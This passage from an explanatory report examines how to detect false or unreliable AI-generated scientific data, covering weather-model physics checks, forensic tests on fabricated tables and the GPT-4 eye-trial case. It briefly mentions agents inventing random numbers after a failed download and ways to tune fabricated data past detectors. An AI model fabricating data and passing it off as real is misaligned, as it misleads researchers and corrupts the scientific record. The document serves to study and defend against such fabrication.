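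Sigg's group tested five colleagues at the Swiss weather service who regularly use webcam images at work. *HuiYanEarth-SAR* (2026) tested 24 people, including two expert interpreters, on satellite radar images. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) tested untrained people on ordinary satellite images.

Two larger tests come from biomedicine. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) showed 816 students real and generated images of mouse kidney tissue. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to reverse the apparent results in published images of proteins and tumours, then tested 24 PhD-level researchers.

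| Images | People tested | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam pictures (Sigg and colleagues) | 5 weather-service staff | 45% | 26% |
| Satellite radar (*HuiYanEarth-SAR*) | 2 expert interpreters | about 65% | 33% |
| Satellite images (*Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*) | Untrained people | 43–67%, depending on the method | 25% |
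| Kidney tissue (Hartung and colleagues) | 526 students with experience of tissue images | 69% | 31% |
| Proteins and tumours (Luo and colleagues) | 24 PhD-level researchers | 38.5% | 38.5% |

The researchers in Luo's test did no better than chance. They saw only the most successful forgeries, because Luo's group typically made five to ten attempts per image and discarded the failures, as a cheat probably would. The best of three commercial detectors did better, but would still rate a real image as more suspicious than a forged one in about a fifth of comparisons.

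The radar result is much weaker evidence. Each person judged 12 images, a quarter of them real, so the two experts saw about six real images between them. The generator's developers ran the test, and two experts are too few to support their claim that people can barely tell its images from real ones.

Experience helped in Hartung's test, where students who had never seen tissue images had a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 46%. Hartung and colleagues expect an experienced pathologist to do better than their student "experts". The evidence from solar physics is less clear. *A Comparative Study on Generative Models for High Resolution Solar Observation Imaging* (2023) tested 20 people with varying expertise, who averaged 4.55 correct answers out of 10, about what guessing would give. Those who rated their expertise higher tended to do better, but the group was small. CUI: Advanced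 Imaging of Matter, a research cluster in Hamburg, reports that 250 scientists could not tell real microscopy images of nanomaterials from generated ones.

Even the students' 69% would be of little use for screening an archive. If 10 out of 1,000 images were AI-generated, people with these rates would flag about 7 of them, along with 307 real images. Hartung's participants also knew that some images were artificial, which probably made them more alert than a reader with no reason to expect a fake.

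These experiments tested whether people could recognise generated images, not whether they could judge if the content was accurate. An ecologist already knows that a downscaled rainfall map comes from a model and needs to know whether the rain fell where the map shows it. When Sigg's group compared generated webcam pictures with real ones from the same moment, the amount of cloud differed in 20–31% of pairs, depending on the camera. Most of these mismatches came from the weather data supplied to the network, so a picture could look real and show the wrong weather.

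Some errors are visible only across several images. In one of Sigg's sequences, the sun stayed in the same place and gradually faded instead of moving across the sky. A viewer who saw only one of those images would have been unlikely to notice the error.

### Are physics-based models easier to check?

Experts can't follow every step of a physics-based climate simulation either. These models contain many interacting parts, and developers tune some of the formulas, such as those for clouds, to match observations.

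O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues argue in *Moving beyond post-hoc XAI* that scientists can sometimes trace a fault in a physics-based model to a particular component. By comparing many climate models, for example, scientists have linked certain biases to how models represent clouds. This has limits, because the components affect one another and a model can give the right answer for the wrong reasons.

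Tracing faults in neural networks is usually harder. Explanation software can show which inputs influenced a prediction, but different methods may give incompatible explanations. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite a study in which 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such disagreements. Rathkopf argues that nobody can trace an error to a particular parameter of a network, so discovering an error does not lead directly to a better model. That is probably too pessimistic for networks with built-in physics. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe one with layers designed to conserve energy, so its developers understand what at least those layers do.

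Being able to trace a fault mainly helps after someone has noticed it. A physics-based rainfall map for a basin without rain gauges, like an AI-generated one, can look plausible and still be wrong.

People make the same mistakes in analysis as agents. Swapped coordinates and mismatched longitudes are ordinary programming errors, and a tired scientist can choose the wrong baseline. Kuznetsov and colleagues accept this but argue that agents make such mistakes on a larger scale. A scientist who uses the wrong baseline may spoil one study, and a colleague may ask about it, whereas an agent can repeat the error in a thousand analyses without that kind of review. Because those results would share the same bias, they could seem to confirm one another.

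## Can physical laws and statistical tests expose false data?

Software can test each of 83 million numbers against a rule, which is more than anyone has time to read. The rules come from physics for weather fields and from statistics for tables. Data that break a rule usually contain an error, but false data can also pass the test.

### Bounds

The simplest rule is a bound, a limit that no real value can cross. Rainfall can't be negative, and a day's lowest temperature can't be above its highest. Checking bounds requires no second dataset and raises few false alarms. But processing can also push values out of bounds. Software that fits smooth curves to move data to a new grid can produce values just below zero beside heavy rain, so a value of −0.01 mm is weak evidence of a fault in the model.

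Developers can satisfy a lower bound of zero by replacing every negative value with zero, which may make the data worse. Suppose 0, 0 and 6 mm of rain fall on three days and a model predicts −3, 1 and 8 mm. The predicted total of 6 mm is right. After the replacement, the values pass the check, but the total rises to 9 mm.

A bound also misses any false value within the normal range. It would catch a July rainfall of −210 mm in the frogs' basin, but not a false value of 210 mm, because that much rain is possible there.

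### Budgets of air, water and energy

A budget tracks a quantity that can't appear from nowhere. The atmosphere's dry air hardly changes in ten days, and its water vapour changes only through evaporation, rain and snow. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, calculated such budgets for ten-day forecasts that started on every day of 2020. Surface pressure measures the weight of the air above, so the mass of dry air is

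$$M_d = \sum_i A_i\left(\frac{p_i}{g} - W_i\right)$$

where $A_i$ is the area of a grid cell, $p_i$ its surface pressure, $g$ gravity and $W_i$ the mass of water vapour above each square metre. Kasteleyn's group fitted a straight line to this mass over the ten days and gave its slope as a percentage per day. GraphCast lost about 0.003% of its dry air a day. That lowers the world's average pressure by roughly 0.03 hectopascals a day, which no forecaster would notice on a map.

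Water and energy do change in reality, so the group subtracted their trends in ERA5. The table gives the results after ten days, along with two measures of balance between variables, also relative to ERA5. FuXi's archived forecasts contained no humidity data, so its budgets are missing.

| Model | Water drift (% per day) | Energy drift (% per day) | Excess wind imbalance (m/s) | Excess vertical imbalance (m²/s²) |
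|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | −0.10 | −0.010 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.27 | −0.018 | +1.8 | −12.3 |
| GraphCast | +0.18 | −0.002 | +2.1 | −19.5 |
| NeuralGCM (hybrid) | +0.02 | +0.003 | −0.5 | −11.9 |
| FuXi | – | – | +28.8 | −33.6 |

By the tenth day, Pangu-Weather's simulated atmosphere was 2.7% drier than ERA5's, and GraphCast's was 1.8% moister. These are real faults, but such faults don't reliably distinguish AI models from physics-based ones. The physics-based HRES lost energy faster than GraphCast did, so a limit strict enough to flag GraphCast's energy drift would flag HRES too. ERA5 doesn't conserve air, water and energy exactly either, because each new batch of observations adds or removes a little of each.

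NeuralGCM also had almost no drift in dry air, but that result deserves little weight because it mostly reflects ERA5. Kasteleyn's group calculated the drift with surface pressure from ERA5, and water vapour makes up only about a quarter of a percent of the atmosphere's mass.

A steady trend in the wind's energy is suspicious, even though that energy alone isn't conserved. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* found that this energy grew during FourCastNet 3's forecasts and shrank during those of most models trained on squared error. The decrease is what one would expect from smoothing.

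A global sum hides errors that cancel. If the frogs' basin gets 70 mm too much rain and another basin of the same size gets 70 mm too little, the total is still right. A budget for the basin alone would reveal the error, but only if the ecologist has independent figures for evaporation and river flow. A developer who wants to pass a global budget check can rescale each forecast until the totals match.

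### Balances between variables

Some laws tie one variable to another at the same place. Air begins to move from high pressure towards low, and the Earth's rotation turns it until it blows along the pressure contours instead of across them. Away from the equator and the ground, large-scale winds come close to this state, which meteorologists call *geostrophic balance*. The wind speed is then

$$V_g = \frac{g}{f}\,\frac{\Delta Z}{\Delta x}, \qquad f = 2\Omega\sin\phi$$

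where $\Delta Z$ is the change in height of a constant-pressure surface over the distance $\Delta x$, $\Omega$ is the Earth's rate of rotation and $\phi$ is the latitude. At 45 degrees, $f$ is about 0.000103 per second. If the surface slopes by 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres, the wind should be

$$V_g = \frac{9.81}{0.000103}\times\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5 \text{ m/s}$$

A map that shows 20 metres per second there, in a calm, straight flow, needs explaining. Air circling a high-pressure system moves faster than this formula predicts, but steady flow can reach at most twice the geostrophic speed, or about 19 metres per second, so curvature can't quite account for the difference. Air speeding up as it enters a jet stream, or rushing out of a thunderstorm, could be out of balance for physical reasons. If there is no such feature nearby, either the wind or the height is probably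 wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

Near the equator, $f$ approaches zero and the formula gives unrealistically strong winds. Kasteleyn's group therefore excluded everything within 10 degrees of the equator, including much of the Amazon and Congo basins.

*Hydrostatic balance* links temperature to height and works in the tropics too. The thickness of the layer between the 850 and 500 hectopascal surfaces is

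$$Z_{500} - Z_{850} = \frac{R\,\bar{T}}{g}\ln\frac{850}{500} \approx 15.5\,\bar{T} \text{ metres}$$

where $R$ is the gas constant for air and $\bar{T}$ is the layer's average temperature in kelvins, with a small correction for moisture. At 270 kelvins, or −3 °C, the layer should be about 4,190 metres thick. If a map gives that thickness but a temperature of 275 kelvins, the two disagree by about 78 metres, even though both values are ordinary.

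FuXi failed Kasteleyn's tests most clearly. Its excess wind imbalance rose from 4.9 metres per second after 12 hours to 28.8 after ten days, so its winds no longer fitted its pressure pattern. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast stayed far closer to ERA5. But wind and pressure can both be wrong and still fit each other, as in GenCast's weak cyclones.

### More balanced than the real atmosphere

All five models in the table ended up closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5, but this doesn't mean their physics is better. Real weather departs slightly from balance, and the processing of ERA5 adds further departures. A smoothed forecast loses these departures along with the fine detail. A balance check should therefore compare a forecast's imbalance with that of a good reference rather than with zero, because a forecast can also fail by having too little imbalance. The effect is small here, since GraphCast's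 19.5 m²/s² corresponds to about 2 metres of height.

Differences in detail can also cause false alarms. According to *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026), GraphCast and Aurora were slightly closer to geostrophic balance than ERA5 at most heights, and ArchesWeather was much closer. Smoothing ERA5 to the level of detail each model resolves removed most of these differences. The models lacked fine detail, which an energy spectrum measures directly, but the relation between wind and pressure was about right for the detail they had.

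As with record heat, the ranking of models can depend on the reference data. Kasteleyn and colleagues compared how quickly temperature falls with height in different models. Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM looked more realistic than HRES when compared with ERA5, but HRES did better than the AI models when compared with ECMWF's own estimates of the weather.

If developers train a model to pass a balance check, passing it is no longer independent evidence.

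### Disturbing the input

A finished map shows only whether its variables fit together. Someone who can run the model can also change the input and check whether the output responds as the atmosphere would. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from the average atmosphere of a season, $\bar{x}$, which the model $N$ would normally begin to change at once. To hold it still, they subtracted that change at every step:

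$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - \left[N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\right]$$

If $x(t)$ equals $\bar{x}$, the right-hand side gives $\bar{x}$ again. Anything that then happens comes from the disturbance they add.

One experiment with Pangu-Weather lowered the 500 hectopascal surface by up to 100 metres over the North Pacific and left the wind, temperature and every other level unchanged. Real air can't stay in that state, because nothing balances the force created by the slope. After an hour, the model produced a wind of about 5 metres per second blowing into the low. After three hours the wind had reached about 10 metres per second and begun to turn clockwise, and after six it ran nearly parallel to the height contours. The low had meanwhile filled from 100 to 58 metres deep. The timing is plausible, because the Earth's rotation takes about nine hours to turn the swing direction of a free pendulum by a quarter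 turn at that latitude.

The other three experiments also gave physically plausible results. Steady heating in the tropics set off waves that spread to higher latitudes, and a trough over the Pacific grew into realistic storms. Weak low-pressure systems in the Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they started more than about 5 hectopascals deep, and removing all the water vapour made even a strong one die away.

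Hakim and Masanam had expected each disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevents it. Instead, the effects spread outwards at realistic speeds, which is good evidence that the network had learned more than a set of familiar maps. But the agreement is qualitative, and they did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. Pangu-Weather is also one of the two models that showed none of Selz and Craig's six characteristics of the butterfly effect, so a model can respond correctly to a disturbance 100 metres deep but incorrectly to a tiny one.

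Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, gave models the correct values for one variable and checked whether the others improved. They ran four models for 60 days. From day 30, when a forecast no longer bears any resemblance to the actual weather, they replaced the forecast temperatures every six hours with those from a reanalysis. Temperature determines the thickness of the air layers, and the slope of those layers determines the wind, so if a model has learned the physics, its winds should gradually become more accurate too. In similar experiments, they inserted the wind or the heights instead.

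They estimated the effect on the variables they had not replaced at 52.2% for Prithvi WxC, 46.2% for Aurora, 42.6% for FourCastNet and 20.5% for GraphCast. The ranking is rough because they tested Prithvi WxC against a different reanalysis from the others and left out GraphCast's top 11 levels. GraphCast had become unstable when they inserted temperatures at all 37. That instability is a reason for caution about using GraphCast this way, but it is only weak evidence about its normal ten-day forecasts, which don't involve overwriting temperatures.

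Other groups have tested models further from familiar conditions. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes tests with patches of swell on an otherwise calm ocean, where theory predicts how the waves should travel. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, the organisers raised the models' sea surface temperatures by 2 and 4 degrees. Some models reproduced the extra warming over land that physics-based models predict, but ArchesWeather did not.

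One unusual response test is to predict past weather from present weather. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, and a simulation run in reverse has to recreate them, so its small errors grow rapidly. But *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* reports that a network trained to predict yesterday's weather from today's stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This backward skill appears to violate the second law of thermodynamics.

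The paper attributes this to training data that leave out small and fast processes. The researchers tested this with a simple mathematical system of eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at the finest time step behaved like a physics-based simulation, in that backward predictions blew up and tiny disturbances grew quickly. But their forecasts of the slow variables had errors about seven times as large. Pangu-Weather's one-hour version also came close to the physical growth of disturbances when it ran continuously, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Part of that loss may come from reusing its own output 24 times a day. Even so, a forecast that fails a physics test may still be accurate, and a model that behaves more physically may predict worse.

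Designing a model to pass response tests is harder than designing one to satisfy a budget, because a tester can always invent another disturbance. The main drawback of response tests is that they require access to the model, and the ecologist has only the rainfall map it produced.

### Laws built into the model

Developers can try to prevent violations instead of detecting them. A *soft constraint* adds a penalty to the training score, which makes violations rarer but still possible. A *hard constraint* makes them impossible, for example by correcting each forecast step or by solving the equations of motion inside the model. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, built conservation of dry air, moisture and energy into a version of FuXi and report that its forecasts then obeyed those laws. Hybrid models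 need more computation to train. According to Kasteleyn, NeuralGCM takes about six times as much as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather.

A constraint corrects the quantity it applies to. This is valuable in a long simulation, where a drift of 0.2% a day would ruin a climate projection within months, but it may not improve the individual values. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in each of ten valleys, and a model predicts 10 mm in nine of them and 35 mm in the tenth. The predicted total is 125 mm instead of 100 mm, so a simple correction multiplies every value by 0.8, giving 8 mm in nine valleys and 28 mm in the tenth. The total is now correct, but the predictions for all ten valleys are wrong instead of just one, and checking the total no longer reveals the error.

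Checking more physical laws would rule out more false data, but not all of it. Three global totals place only three conditions on 83 million numbers. Local balances add many more, but a map can obey every physical law and still show the wrong weather, as a real map from last Tuesday would if it were labelled as today's.

*PhysXAI* (Mahapatra and Raj, 2026) proposes a network that would flag violations of physical laws, mark where they occur on the map and identify the law involved. The proposal is still theoretical. The paper includes performance figures, but according to its checklist the results have yet to be generated, and its conclusion describes the evaluation as "planned".

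Its definition of a "physical hallucination" also shows how hard it is to set a threshold. A forecast qualifies if any violation exceeds the 99.9th percentile of normal values, or if one exceeds the 95th percentile and the forecast is more accurate than usual. On any one test, 5% of normal states exceed the lower limit. With five independent tests, about 23% would exceed at least one. If half of those forecasts are also more accurate than usual, more than a tenth of sound forecasts would count as hallucinations. By design, the definition excludes forecasts that are wrong but consistent, such as 210 mm of rain in a basin that got 140 mm.

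### Digits, repeats and missing correlations

Tables of measurements offer fewer physical laws to check, so investigators of fraud look for traces of how the numbers arose. The last digit of a precise measurement is nearly random. If somebody measures 200 tree trunks to the nearest millimetre, each final digit should appear about 20 times. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits, and so do language models. A standard measure of the mismatch is

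$$\chi^2 = \sum_{d=0}^{9}\frac{(O_d - E)^2}{E}$$

where $O_d$ is how often digit $d$ occurs and $E$ is the expected count. If 7 and 8 each appear 36 times and the other digits 16 times each, $\chi^2$ is 32. Random digits would produce a value that high about once in 5,000 tables.

Genuine data can fail this test badly. Many automatic rain gauges record in steps of 0.2 mm, so all their readings end in an even digit. Observers round to the nearest 5, and converting inches to millimetres also leaves patterns in the digits. The test also misses data fabricated by computer code. The random numbers that the agents generated after a failed download would probably have passed, since a random-number function produces evenly spread digits. The test also needs plenty of data. In the ecologist's table of twelve monthly totals, each digit should occur 1.2 times on average, which is too few to show anything.

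Investigators also look for repeated blocks of values, suspiciously smooth sequences and an absence of gaps. Instruments break and observers fall ill, so a long field record with no missing values is odd. But a stuck sensor also produces repeated values, and a reanalysis never has gaps. Adding some noise and deleting a few rows can get generated data past these tests.

Missing correlations are more informative. July temperatures at 100 mountain stations should fall with altitude, by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometre. If someone generates the temperatures and altitudes separately, their correlation will usually be between −0.2 and 0.2. False alarms occur when the real data shouldn't be expected to show a strong correlation. Stations at about the same altitude will show little, and cold air pooling in valleys can weaken it further. The test will also miss false data from a generator that has learned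 the relationship and reproduces it.

### Averages that whole numbers cannot produce

The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. Suppose a table lists an average of 3.47 frogs per plot for 25 plots. The total number of frogs must be a whole number, but 86 frogs would give 86/25 = 3.44 and 87 would give 3.48, so the average cannot be 3.47.

With 25 plots, only 25 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings can occur, so an invented average has a one-in-four chance of passing. If a table contained ten independently invented averages, all ten would pass about once in a million times. The test becomes weaker as the number of plots grows, and with 100 or more, every two-decimal average is possible. It doesn't apply to rainfall or temperature, because they aren't counts.

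A failed test proves that the table is wrong as described, but the cause may be an innocent mistake. For example, if six of the 25 plots flooded and the table doesn't mention it, 66 frogs in the remaining 19 plots give a mean of 3.47. Averaging several visits to each plot can also produce fractional counts. An agent needs no training to get past GRIM, because it will pass every time if it invents 25 whole-number counts and then calculates their mean.

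*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes two related methods. SPRITE reconstructs datasets that could have produced a published summary, which can show that all the possible ones are absurd. The Carlisle method checks whether the groups in a randomised trial differ at the start by about as much as chance would predict. In an analysis of 5,087 trials, it flagged about 1.6% of those that journals had not retracted. Nobody knows how many of those unretracted trials were sound, so this figure isn't the method's false-alarm rate. Ecologists could apply the same idea to experiments that randomly assign plots to treatments, but not to surveys.

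### The eye-surgery dataset of 2023

In a well-known early case from medicine, a group led by the Italian ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare used GPT-4 with its data-analysis tool in 2023 to invent a clinical trial. The fake trial compared two kinds of corneal transplant in 300 imaginary patients with keratoconus, an eye disease, and showed clearly better results for one operation, as the group had instructed. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), a real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both operations up to two years after surgery.

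*Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu to screen the data. They found that many patients' names didn't match their recorded sex, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and eyesight before the operation didn't correlate with eyesight after it.

The researcher M. Wjst examined the same file for a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* He found no missing values, an improbable number of patients aged exactly 17, and planned operations on weekends. Two variables had unevenly distributed second and third digits. He considered the data plainly fake, but disagreed that the missing correlation between eyesight before and after surgery was a clue, since he would not expect a strong correlation for this operation. A missing correlation helps to expose false data only if the examiner knows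 that real data would show one.

Several of the best clues came from everyday knowledge about patients and hospitals. Similar clues in frog data include breeding calls recorded in the dry season, or a survey dated to a day when snow had closed the only road. Statistical software won't find these unless someone who knows the place writes a rule to check for them.

### Newer fakes and newer detectors

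In a larger test that Wjst later joined, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies and ran 304 forensic tests on them, of which 103 found signs of fabrication. They then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding those signs, put them into a customised version of the model and generated 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests on the new datasets found signs of fabrication, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic.

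Those 14 flags may be no more than genuine data would raise. If each test wrongly flags 5% of genuine datasets, 304 tests will produce about 15 false alarms. Not all of the checks were significance tests, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that the refined datasets were close to the limit of what such methods can detect. The researchers produced these datasets using written instructions, without retraining the model.

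Fabricating data is even easier with real summary statistics. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, GPT-4o received descriptive statistics from a real database of surgical patients and produced tables that closely resembled it. Someone fabricating rainfall data could try the same, since averages and ranges are freely available for most of the world.

Trained detectors look for subtler patterns. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, had GPT-4o write 976 papers about language technology with invented results, and collected 1,012 recent papers by people. Their detector uses another language model to measure how improbable a table's text and digits are:

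$$\text{mismatch} = \text{PPL}(\text{digits}) - \text{PPL}(\text{text})$$

PPL stands for perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the text. A fabricated table tends to have conventional headings but unusual numbers, so its mismatch is large. The detector also uses simpler clues. Invented tables repeat values more often, contain more regular sequences and vary less in their number of decimal places, while real tables contain more differences and percentages that are consistent with each other.

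When the developers allowed about 5% false alarms, the best version caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o papers. It caught only 21.8% of papers by GPT-5.2, a newer model whose output was not used in training. Three doctoral students who judged tables by eye did somewhat better than chance.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 20 of them fabricated with the newer model. The detector would flag about four of the fabricated papers and 53 honest ones. Huang and colleagues sensibly recommend using it only to decide which papers to examine by hand. Someone fabricating data could also generate many tables, run the detector on each, and submit the one with the lowest score.

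The detector relies on one field's reporting habits, which may not carry over to rainfall or species counts. A version for ecology would need to be tested on hundreds of genuine field tables, including ones with rounded readings, data from broken sensors and undocumented gaps, to measure how often it flags genuine data as fake. It would also need to be tested on fake tables that an agent had computed from invented raw data, because those have the consistent arithmetic expected of a real table.

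## How can a user tell where a model is guessing?

The July rainfall figure of 210 mm for the frogs' basin may be little more than a guess if the model had no data from anywhere similar. The figure is physically possible, and a test of digits or repeated values wouldn't flag it. Nobody has measured rainfall in the basin, so the ecologist needs indirect evidence. She can measure how much the basin differs from the training data, look at the uncertainty the model reports, or test how well the model predicts real observations withheld from its training.

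### Distance from the training data

In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) propose a *dissimilarity index*, which measures how unlike the training data a new place is. For a species distribution model, the software calculates it in four steps:

1. It divides each predictor, such as rainfall or temperature, by its standard deviation in the training data, so that millimetres and degrees become comparable.
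2. It multiplies each predictor by its importance in the model, for example how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles that predictor's values.
3. It finds the training site closest to the new place in these units.
4. It divides that distance by the average distance between all pairs of training sites.

As a formula, the index for a new place $k$ is

$$\text{DI}_k = \frac{\min_i d(k,i)}{\bar d}, \qquad d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_{a,j}-x_{b,j})^2}$$

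where $x_{a,j}$ is the rescaled value of predictor $j$ at place $a$, $w_j$ is its importance and $\bar d$ is the average distance between training sites. An index of 0 means that some training site has exactly the same conditions. Above 1, the new place differs more from its closest match than two training sites differ from each other on average.

Suppose all the wet sites in the frog records are cool, while the basin is wet and warm. The training site most similar to the basin differs from it by one standard deviation in rainfall and two in temperature. If both predictors have an importance of 1, the distance is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\approx 2.24$. If the average distance between training sites is 1.7, the index is $2.24/1.7\approx 1.3$. A check of each variable's range would accept the basin, because the records include both wet sites and warm sites.

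The threshold for the index comes from *cross-validation*, the usual way to estimate a model's error. Modellers divide the records into groups called folds, train the model on all but one fold and predict the remaining one, repeating this for every fold. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index for each training site using only sites in other folds. They discard any value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile, and take the largest remaining value as the threshold. If the quartiles are 0.1 and 0.3, for example, the threshold can be at most 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

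Places at or below the threshold form the *area of applicability*, where the cross-validation error should hold on average. The basin, at 1.3, is far outside it. The exact border is partly a convention, since the 2020 preprint of *Predicting into unknown space?* used the 95th percentile of the training values instead.

### How well the index finds errors

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 81 invented response variables for Europe, each calculated from six climate variables, so that they knew the right answer for every cell of the map. They sampled each variable at 25 to 100 random places and trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They ran 972 such tests. The true error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability, but was much larger outside it.

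In one example with 50 sampling sites, the variable ranged from 0 to 1 and the cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.44 outside it, where the predictions were useless. The index was highest in the Alps and on the west coast of Norway. The error for the whole map was still only 0.10, so that score alone would not have shown the large errors outside the area. These figures imply that roughly 3% of the map lay outside it.

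The index is less informative inside the border. Meyer and Pebesma also used it to estimate the error in each cell, but on average these estimates explained only 21% of the variation in the true error. The index is therefore more reliable for excluding the Alps than for choosing between two ordinary valleys.

The simulations were also a favourable test because the models received every variable that determined the response. In reality, a frog species may be absent from a suitable valley because of a disease, or because it never crossed a ridge to get there. If the model has no data on either, its map can be wrong about the valley even when the valley is well inside the area of applicability.

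The importance weights can also make the index too low. An underspecified model might fit the frog records using rainfall alone. Temperature would then have a weight of zero, and the warm basin would get an index of 0 if one training site had the same rainfall. The ecologist can guard against this by repeating the calculation with equal weights, although the index is then somewhat less accurate when the model's weights are right. In the example with 50 sites, the correlation between the index and the true error was 0.71 with the model's weights and 0.62 with equal weights.

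A single false record can also make an unfamiliar place look familiar, because the index depends only on the closest training site. One misidentified frog at 20 °C would bring other hot valleys inside the area of applicability. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that also counts how many training sites lie within the threshold distance of a given place. If a hot valley has a count of 1, the photograph behind that record is worth checking.

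### Gaps behind published maps

In *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, Meyer and Pebesma (2022) examined the data behind three global maps, of a soil property, a leaf trait and the abundance of nematodes (tiny soil worms). The samples were concentrated in Europe and North America, where they clustered around heavily studied places. The nematode map showed values for central Africa and north-east Asia, although it had no samples from either region.

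Global maps often leave out Antarctica, presumably because its conditions are so obviously different. Other gaps are harder to spot, such as places where temperature and rainfall are each ordinary but their combination is unusual. The 2022 comparison used distances on the ground instead of the dissimilarity index. Because a distant place can have a familiar climate, the comparison shows where samples are missing, but not how much of each map falls outside its area of applicability.

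Errors can also pass from one map to the next. Meyer and Pebesma note that a widely used set of global soil maps took some of its inputs from WorldClim, a modelled climate dataset. Other researchers then used the soil maps to predict nematodes and places where trees could grow. Researchers at each stage treated modelled values as true. The dissimilarity index is also calculated as if its inputs were true. If the frogs' basin gets 140 mm of rain but the input value is 210 mm, the index is calculated for a basin that gets 210 mm.

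### When the model's versions agree

*Expanding agroforestry can increase nitrate retention*, which includes global maps of nitrogen turnover in soil, mentions the area of applicability but does not calculate it. It relies instead on how much the trees of a random forest disagree, and reports strong disagreement in deserts, polar regions and other places without observations.

Trees don't have to disagree in such places. Each tree sorts the training sites into branches and predicts the average of the branch a new site falls into. For a valley hotter than any training site, every tree uses its hottest branch, and these averages may be almost identical. Meyer and Pebesma show a random forest whose uncertainty interval stays equally wide however far the input moves beyond the training data. In their European example, the map of disagreement also looked quite different from the map of true errors.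 Strong disagreement is therefore a good reason to doubt a prediction, but close agreement doesn't show that a prediction for an unfamiliar place is reliable.

Weather or rainfall models in an ensemble can also agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose five versions of a model predict 200, 205, 210, 215 and 220 mm of rain for the basin. Their standard deviation is about 8 mm, but if they share a wet bias and the true figure is 140 mm, their average is 70 mm too high.

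Turning an ensemble's forecasts into a probability also takes evidence. Rathkopf, drawing on the philosopher Wendy Parker, notes that if 30 of 100 forecasts show rain, the chance of rain isn't necessarily 30%. The forecasts come from modelling choices, not random draws from nature. A weather service can look up earlier days on which 30 of 100 forecasts showed rain. If it rained on 45% of those days, 45% is the better estimate for tomorrow, provided tomorrow resembles them.

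### An interval from 99 past errors

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to build an interval around a new prediction. It works with any model, even one whose inner workings are unknown.

Suppose a rainfall model has made predictions for 99 gauged sites that were not in its training data. The ecologist sorts the errors from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. If the 90th error is 33 mm, she extends each new prediction by 33 mm in both directions, so the 210 mm predicted for the basin becomes an interval from 177 to 243 mm.

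The reasoning behind the 90th error is simple. Together with the unknown error of the new prediction, there are 100 errors. If the new place is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. In 90 of those 100 cases it is no larger than the 90th of the old errors, so the interval contains the truth with a probability of at least 90%. In general, with $n$ past errors and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the user takes the error with rank

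$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this gives 90. With only nine past errors, a 95% interval would need the tenth, which doesn't exist, so nine are too few.

The intervals contain the true value 90% of the time on average over all new places, but not necessarily for each kind of place. If 90 of every 100 predictions are for lowlands and 10 are for mountains, the overall rate would be 90% even if the intervals contained the true value in 95% of the lowland cases and only 45% of the mountain cases.

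The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones, and climate change can make them differ. Suppose the past errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 20 mm, which gives the limit of 33 mm. If unfamiliar weather doubles the standard deviation to 40 mm, the interval stays the same but contains the truth only about 59% of the time.

A weather service can notice within weeks that its intervals are too narrow and widen them, because new observations arrive every day, but nobody can do that for a projection of 2080. Using a model in a new region causes the same problem. If all 99 gauges used to set the interval are in valleys and the model greatly overestimates precipitation over mountains, it may give an interval of 177 to 243 mm for a mountain basin where the true value is 140 mm. Statisticians can give more weight to past errors from conditions like those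 in the basin, but only if the data include such conditions.

### Filters for generated samples

A diffusion model provides another possible sign of trouble while it turns noise into a map or picture. At every step, the network estimates what the finished sample will look like. Aithal and colleagues measure how much this estimate varies over a chosen range of steps:

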